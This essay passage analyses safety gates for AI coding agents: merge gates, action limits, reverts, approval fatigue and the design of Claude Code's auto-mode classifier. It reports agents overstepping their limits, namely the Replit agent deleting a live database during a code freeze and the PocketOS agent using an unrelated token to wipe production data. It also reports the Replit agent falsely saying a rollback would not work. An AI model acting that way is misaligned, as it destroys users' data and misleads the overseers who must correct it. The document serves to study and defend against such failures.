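A code change has no quantity like this. No amount of changed code is dangerous in itself, since one wrong character can do more harm than 10,000 new lines. The harm also depends on facts outside the change, such as what data the code will process. The safe state is the closest match, since rejecting a change leaves the old code running, which is safe only if the old code is safe.

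### No procedure can judge every program

Ideally, a merge gate would work out what new code will do when it runs. No program can do this for all code. Suppose someone writes a checker that can read any program and always say correctly whether it will delete the customer table. A programmer could defeat it with a program that does the following:

1. Run the checker on this program's own code.
2. If the answer is "will not delete", delete the table.
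3. If the answer is "will delete", stop without touching anything.

Either answer is wrong, so the checker cannot exist. The argument is a version of one Alan Turing published in 1936, and it applies to almost any question about what a program will do.

This result rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a gate can still be useful because it can reject any program whose safety it cannot determine. The trapped-ion laboratory's filter did this when its simulator reached no definite result. Such a gate also blocks some harmless programs, but teams can reduce how many by restricting what a change can contain. For example, a file that only lists a database's tables and columns is much easier to check than a general program.

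Even a perfect prediction would not reveal that a company had asked for the wrong accounts to be deleted.

### Stand-ins for harm

Merge gates therefore rely on features of a change that tend to accompany harm. Osmani lists several measures that teams use as quality gates, including unit tests, line length, branching complexity and mutation testing, in which a tool alters the code to check whether the tests detect the change. These measures are useful, but a harmful change can pass any of them.

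| What the gate checks | Why it helps | A harmful change that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | Payment code can do more damage than styling | A wrong formula in a file that nobody marked as sensitive |
| Size | Large changes are harder to review | One missing multiplication |
| Test results | They show what the code does with chosen inputs | A fault that nobody wrote a test for |
| Permissions requested | New access creates new ways to do harm | Code that misuses access it already has |

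The missing multiplication is a real case. Moonwell is a cryptocurrency lending platform where borrowers put up tokens as collateral. If the collateral's value falls too far, other users can repay part of the loan and take the collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. A program called an oracle supplies the prices. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* describes how a pull request that a contributor wrote with Claude Opus 4.6 introduced an error in the price of a token called cbETH. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, another cryptocurrency, so the calculation should have been

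1.12 × price of ether in dollars ≈ $2,200.

The new code left out the price of ether and gave the price of cbETH as $1.12, too low by a factor of nearly 2,000. In February 2026, liquidators took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the correct price. Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million in bad debt.

Limits on size, files or permissions would not have caught this. A test of whether the price was sensible could have, but Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy said there was none. Ohtamaa thinks that automated integration tests catch such errors whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and that Claude could have written the tests. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later said senior developers could have made the same mistake.

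The missing test would have compared the new price with the market price, which is a much more direct measure of the harm than the number of lines changed. A merge gate can therefore measure some harms if it runs the code on realistic data and somebody has thought of the right comparison.

A fixed rule can also stop some harmful changes without running them. When a user publishes an app on Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps with a coding agent, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. For example, if an agent renames a column from "phone" to "mobile", publishing drops the old column and every phone number in it unless the user confirms that this is a rename. The rule works because the change itself shows that a column is being removed, but it would probably miss code that deletes customer records one by one.

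### Damage without a merge

Merge gates are no help when an agent does damage directly. Three of the best-documented incidents seem to have happened this way.

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software companies. The database held records of 1,206 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to live data because development and production shared one database, which the team had not realised. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but the freeze was only an instruction to the model. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025).

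Replit had no gate between its agent and the live data. Within days its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and production databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent now cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

In December 2025, an Amazon service that helps cloud customers track their spending reportedly went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* summarises reports that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes, and that it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. Amazon disputes this account and blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. According to The Decoder, Amazon said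 that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon later required peer review for production access. On either account, a narrower role would probably have prevented the outage.

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. The founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when a credential did not match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The next morning,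 customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of who they were.

Railway already had a gate for this, but it did not cover the API, the interface for programs, which the agent used. Users who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered the data. The company also extended the 48-hour delay to the API (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*, 2026). Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway had not made the choice obvious.

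These incidents don't show how often agents cause damage. Direct commands are probably overrepresented among them, because a deleted database is easy to trace to an agent, while a fault in merged code may look like any other bug. Companies also dispute AI's role. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference was removed before a meeting. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated wiki.

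### Limits at the point of action

The Therac-25's new turntable interlock and single-pulse shutdown acted on the running machine. The FDA's review of AECL's software changes was the closest thing to a merge gate, and the agency did not rely on the review alone.

This suggests that the best counterpart of an interlock is a limit on what running code and agents can do. Crane makes a similar argument: the system that receives a destructive command should enforce the limit, because a model can ignore its instructions. Several quantities could play the part of the radiation dose:

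| Quantity | Where to measure it | Possible limit | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows deleted | In the database, before the deletion is final | 1,000 a day | One customer deleted by mistake |
| Money paid out | In the payment service | Refunds above $50 need approval | Many small refunds |
| Errors during a staged release | On the servers running the new version | Twice the usual rate | Wrong answers that raise no error, such as Moonwell's price |
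| Credentials used | In the service that accepts them | No production access from a staging task | Misuse of access that the task needs |

The refund rule is an example from Hong and colleagues. The other limits are illustrations, and each team would have to choose its own.

Du and colleagues recommend a strong version of this for scientific equipment: a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system that gives the agent read-only access except to the channels a task needs to change. The restriction would apply to any script the agent wrote, and no change to the agent's code could lift it. The gateway could also limit how fast the agent sends commands.

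A limit also has to act before too much damage is done. The single-pulse shutdown let one excessive pulse through, which was tolerable because an overdose built up over many pulses. At PocketOS one command did all the damage, so a limit would have had to act before the command took effect. Many databases can delete rows provisionally, count them and cancel the deletion if there are too many. Counting doesn't help with storage volumes, because deleting one is a single action whether it holds test data or a company's bookings. The gate therefore has to restrict volume deletion altogether.

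A staged release is more like the shutdown, because harm builds up while the gate measures it. Suppose one request in 1,000 normally fails, and a faulty version triples that rate. After 1,000 requests, the team would expect three errors instead of one, which could easily be chance. After 20,000, it would expect 60 instead of 20, and a limit of 40 would distinguish the two versions almost every time. But by then the faulty version has caused about 40 more failures than the normal one would have. That is acceptable if a failure means a page that did not load, but not if it means a payment to the wrong person.

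Limits at the point of action cover merged code, agents' commands and human mistakes alike, but they cannot entirely replace merge gates. A count of deleted rows does not show whether the deletion was right. A monthly clean-up might properly remove a million expired records, while a single wrong deletion could destroy someone's medical history. The count would also miss a weakened login check, which deletes nothing.

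The limits are also often defined in settings or code, which an agent could change through a pull request. A merge gate can guard against this well by requiring a code owner to approve changes to the files that define the limits.

### Which damage a revert repairs

A revert restores the old code, but it does not undo what the new code did while it was running.

| Damage | What a revert does | What else the team needs |
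|---|---|---|
| Broken page | Repairs it once the old code is live again | Usually nothing |
| Deleted data | Stops the code from deleting more | A backup stored elsewhere, or a delay before deletion is final |
| Leaked password or key | Removes it from the current files, but not from their history or from copies | A new key, and a check on how anyone used the old one |
| Faulty published package | Nothing for people who have already installed it | A corrected version and a warning |
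| Collateral sold at the wrong price | Corrects later prices | Money to compensate borrowers |

Lopopolo's argument that corrections take little effort is convincing for a broken page but not for a leaked key. Revert rates such as Vercel's have the same limitation, because they mostly count faults that a revert could fix. Teams that want few blocking gates could therefore reserve them for damage that a revert can't undo.

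Hosting platforms can make some damage reversible by delaying permanent deletion. Railway waits 48 hours, and Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days. The delay applies whether or not the deletion was a mistake, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasons. For accidental deletion of a whole database, this is probably better than a gate designed to recognise bad deletions.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes because the loss was obvious. If an agent deleted a little-used archive on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour delay would run out on Sunday afternoon, perhaps before anyone returned to work. The delay also does not keep the service running, and it may cover only some kinds of deletion. Replit warns that recovering a removed database is different from restoring deleted rows.

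Backups also need protection from deletion. According to Crane, Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups on the same volume as its data, so one command deleted both. This common-cause failure left PocketOS working from a three-month-old copy until Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab says Railway also held separate disaster backups offsite and now delays the deletion of ordinary backups too.

Once a key has leaked or a package has reached other people's computers, a delay cannot undo that. The gate has to act before the key or package leaves the company, and a merge gate that scans for keys can help prevent key leaks.

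### When stopping does harm

Blocking a change is safe only if the current situation is safe, and at Moonwell it was not. Monitoring detected the wrong price, and strict caps on borrowing and supply prevented further use of the token. But correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and nobody could bypass them. Such a delay is a pause gate, which normally gives users time to examine a change before it takes effect, but here it kept the wrong price in place.

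It is less clear how much harm the delay did. Protos reports that liquidations continued after the caps took effect. Rekt's *Moonwell* describes "four minutes of chaos" and says liquidators had already taken all 1,096 cbETH by the time the borrowing cap fell. If Rekt's account is right, even a one-hour approval process would have been too slow, and only a check on the price itself could have saved the collateral.

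A security fix raises the same problem when attackers are already using the hole. Suppose an attack costs a company $50,000 a day, and an unreviewed fix has a 2% chance of causing $500,000 of damage. The expected damage from skipping review is

0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000,

which is what the attack costs in about five hours. A review that takes longer than that does more harm than it can prevent, even if the reviewer would catch every fault.

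With the Therac-25, too, switching off the beam for a moment was safe, but withdrawing the machine for months could leave a cancer patient without treatment. In February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop using the machine routinely, but it still allowed them to treat a patient whose need outweighed the risk, if they used extreme caution and strictly followed the operating procedures.

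A team can reduce the conflict by deciding in advance which actions make the system safer and exempting them from the pause. Good candidates are returning to a revision that has already passed every gate and switching off a new feature. Some systems are harder to make safe. If Moonwell had been able to halt all liquidations, it could have protected borrowers from the false price, but doing so would also have exposed lenders to losses whenever the price of the collateral really fell.

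## Who decides after a gate has paused the work

When a gate pauses work, someone or something has to decide whether the work may continue. If that decision is nearly always yes, the pause gives little protection. In the first accident at Tyler, the Therac-25 stopped itself after the overdose, and the operator restarted it by pressing one key.

### Why the operators pressed "P"

Leveson and Turner report that pressing "P" to resume treatment after a pause was standard operating procedure at Hamilton. One operator involved in an accident testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. The machine often reported a low dose rate or a tilt in the beam, and the usual response was to turn it back on. If that failed, a technician or the hospital's physicist would get it running. Most of the messages had nothing to do with patients' safety, so each harmless restart gave operators more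 reason to restart the next time.

The console at Tyler gave the operator no reason to treat this pause differently. The only explanation of "Malfunction 54" at the clinic was a sheet on the side of the machine that read "dose input 2". According to *Medical Devices*, AECL had expected to use such messages only during its own development work. The display also showed an underdose, so it was natural to try to deliver the rest. Leveson and Turner conclude that operators cannot be made responsible for catching errors they have no way to detect.

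Ed Miller of the FDA drew the broader lesson that making a machine as easy as possible to use may conflict with safety. The "P" key let operators resume quickly after a pause, which saved time when the pause was harmless but was dangerous in the rare case when the problem was serious.

### One dangerous command in each session

Coding agents give developers a similar way to resume paused work. In manual mode, Claude Code asks permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with Vercel's silent reviews, the high approval rate is ambiguous, because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore tested how people respond to a command they should refuse.

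A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a learned classifier replaces most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

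Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

As the right-hand column shows, testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

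The left-hand column shows how many blocks a weak release step can undo. If auto mode had referred each of its 937 blocks to the testers, and they had answered as they did in the study, only 137 commands would have stayed blocked. People would probably pay more attention to a rare warning than to a routine prompt, but the study did not measure by how much.

### How much weight the study can bear

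The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, and a developer guarding a database that customers depend on might well read the prompts more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, so they should have been more likely to refuse. Developers who use an agent every day have also seen far more prompts than any tester saw in one session.

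Fatigue may explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%. Someone who approves everything quickly will reach 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads each one, so the later group may contain more careless people.

Anthropic also built the classifier and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the study. But the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and these limitations probably don't explain the whole gap.

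Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. An AI model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from users who had agreed to share data. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

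Many users had already given up on prompts, so without a classifier they would realistically have had no check at all. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 43% of active command-line users had a blanket rule for an interpreter such as Python, like the rules OpenAI found among its own users.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode combines fixed rules, a learned classifier and a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and its current documentation describe roughly this sequence:

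1. Fixed rules come first. A "deny" rule blocks an action and an "ask" rule forces a prompt, whatever the classifier would have decided. Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither does editing files inside the project, because version control keeps the old versions. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command.
2. A fast filter gives a yes or no answer on everything else, with instructions to err towards blocking.
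3. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines it again and reasons step by step before deciding.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's explanations, because an agent might argue that the user had implicitly approved the action. It also does not see the output of the agent's tools, because an attacker could plant instructions there. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse at catching overreach. Withholding it removes one link between the agent and the classifier, a shared source of information. Another link remains, because both are Anthropic models and may share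 misunderstandings.

The second look reduces interruptions but lets more overreach through. In 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full classifier blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, adding the second look raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full classifier's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

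In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. A person at a pause has to make the same judgement about whether anyone has authorised the particular action.

The miss rate also depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the permitted scope or risk unclear, and found a miss rate of 81%. This is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because ordinary work contains fewer such requests, but a team that gives vague instructions should expect a higher miss rate than Anthropic's.

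The return to a person after three blocks may also come too late. If an agent makes three separate overreaching attempts and the classifier misses each with a probability of 17%, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43.

When the fallback does work, it leaves the decision to a person in the middle of a long session, which is when the testers performed worst.

The August announcement also reports that none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against the latest Claude models was 0.09% without any safeguards, so the models themselves account for most of this result. Willison (2026) would like to see more independent confirmation.

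Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode cannot simply replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement still advises users to review those changes themselves. This advice is consistent with the tester study only if the review is careful. A team that reviews by clicking through the usual prompts might catch one dangerous command in seven.

### When the gate is right and the person says yes

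Even when a gate pauses every overreaching action, the user may approve many of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. In one version, an AI reviewer correctly referred all seven to the user, but users approved 46% of them.

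Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport, although nobody had asked it to, and no real money or data was at risk. But 36% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Detecting the risk was not enough to prevent this, just as it was not enough at Vercel, where a person approved a high-risk change that the team later rolled back.

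### What this does to each position

These results are evidence against one kind of gate, frequent prompts for a busy person to approve each command. Supporters of non-learned gates should be willing to give up most such prompts. The tester study did not include a fixed rule that refuses commands outright, so it cannot show whether learned gates are better than non-learned ones. A deny rule applies to the fiftieth command just as it does to the first, but it would have stopped the study's commands only if somebody had listed them in a form that matched. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses the same command if an option comes between the two words.

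The study gives supporters of AI reviewers good evidence that a classifier can replace routine prompts, but much weaker evidence for removing the remaining gates. The classifier let through 116 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, and auto mode itself still applies fixed rules before the classifier.

People who hold the whole organisation responsible can point out that the Therac-25's operators were following normal procedure. AECL had designed a machine that could stop dozens of times a day and be restarted with one key, and clinics had come to accept this. Similarly, a company decides how often its agents interrupt people, what those people see, and whether anyone supports them when they refuse to let an agent continue.

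### Fewer pauses and better information

One remedy is to ask for approval less often, and for whole plans instead of individual actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality and not its safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. However, a plan cannot cover everything an agent does when something goes wrong. The agent at PocketOS was doing a routine task until a credential failed, so individual actions still need limits even after someone has approved the plan.

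People can also supervise without approving each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong. Interrupting works for slow mistakes but not for a deletion that takes nine seconds.

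Asking for approval less often would not be enough alone, because even early in a session the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Part of the problem may be what the prompts show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which actions were approved automatically and 31 in which the prompts were uninformative. One prompt was for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

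The Therac-25's "Malfunction 54" message didn't explain the problem to the operator, and AECL's final plan replaced such codes with meaningful messages. A useful prompt before a deletion would show the name of the database, the number of records and the date when someone last restored a backup. The system should look up these facts itself, because an agent's description could mislead a person just as it could mislead a classifier.

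### Making the release harder

AECL's final plan also replaced the one-key restart. Any interruption by the dose-measuring system suspended treatment, and the operator had to enter every setting again. AECL had wanted to keep the one-key restart for some dose-rate and beam-tilt malfunctions, but the FDA refused because it regarded these as safety interlocks. At Tyler, the first patient was already getting up, and re-entering the settings would probably have given him time to reach the door.

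In a code pipeline, a full stop could mean ending the agent's session and withdrawing its credentials until a person starts a new session. Claude Code currently requires much less to release a blocked action. The user opens a list of recent denials, selects one and presses "r", which tells the agent that it may try again. Unlike a Therac-25 operator pressing "P", the user at least has to find the action first.

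A full stop gives people time, but they also need a way to find the cause. At Hamilton, the machine suspended treatment after the fifth pause, but a technician found nothing wrong and the clinic treated six more patients that day. Full stops are too disruptive for a gate with many false alarms. A clinic with 40 malfunctions a day could hardly have reset the machine after each one, so stricter stops would have pressured AECL to find out why malfunctions were so frequent.

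A second person helps if they have different information or different incentives. AECL's first plan included a shutdown that only administrative staff could reset, so an operator with a waiting patient could not release it. But if two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch only

1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%.

Two people may do worse than that if each relies on the other. At Tyler, the second person was the hospital's physicist. After the first accident, he found the machine's calibration within specification, and the clinic used the machine for the rest of the day.

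The second reviewer could also be an AI. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that adding such a reviewer to an automated guardrail removed some errors but also led it to reject actions that the user had authorised. More false refusals could lead users back to turning the gate off.

A team could also require a written reason for each approval. No study here tested this, and people in a hurry might type "ok" every time. The requirement would work better if the reason had to name the exact action and its target. Auto mode already applies a similar standard to the user's messages, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push but "clean up the repo" does not. A written reason would also have left a record at Bashi AI, where nobody could later tell which approvals relayed a human decision. Like the approval, the reason would have to come through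 a channel that the agent cannot use.

### Actions that nobody can approve on the spot

The remaining option is to block some kinds of action outright, so that nobody has to decide during the work. In Yan's study, one group could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of its overreaching actions, more than either of the other groups. None of the day's tasks required access to private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any required action, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They could not have known this in advance, and "never" rules for other kinds of action blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

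An "ask" rule postpones the decision until a moment when the person wants the task finished, so it may be less cautious than it looks. A team should therefore decide beforehand how the gate will handle the most damaging actions, such as deleting a production database or sending customer data outside the company.

Claude Code offers two ways to block an action regardless of what the user wants, but only one is non-learned. A "hard deny" is a rule in ordinary language that the classifier applies, so it is still a learned gate and can misjudge a case. Users can also get around it by leaving auto mode. A deny rule in an administrator's settings is non-learned and takes effect before the classifier, and developers cannot override it. Withholding the credential is still safer for the worst actions.

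If such a rule can be switched off, everyone who relies on it should be able to see when it is off. Leveson reviewed several newer safety-critical interfaces and found that some let operators turn off alarms without any sign that the alarms were off. The next operator would then take silence to mean that nothing was wrong.
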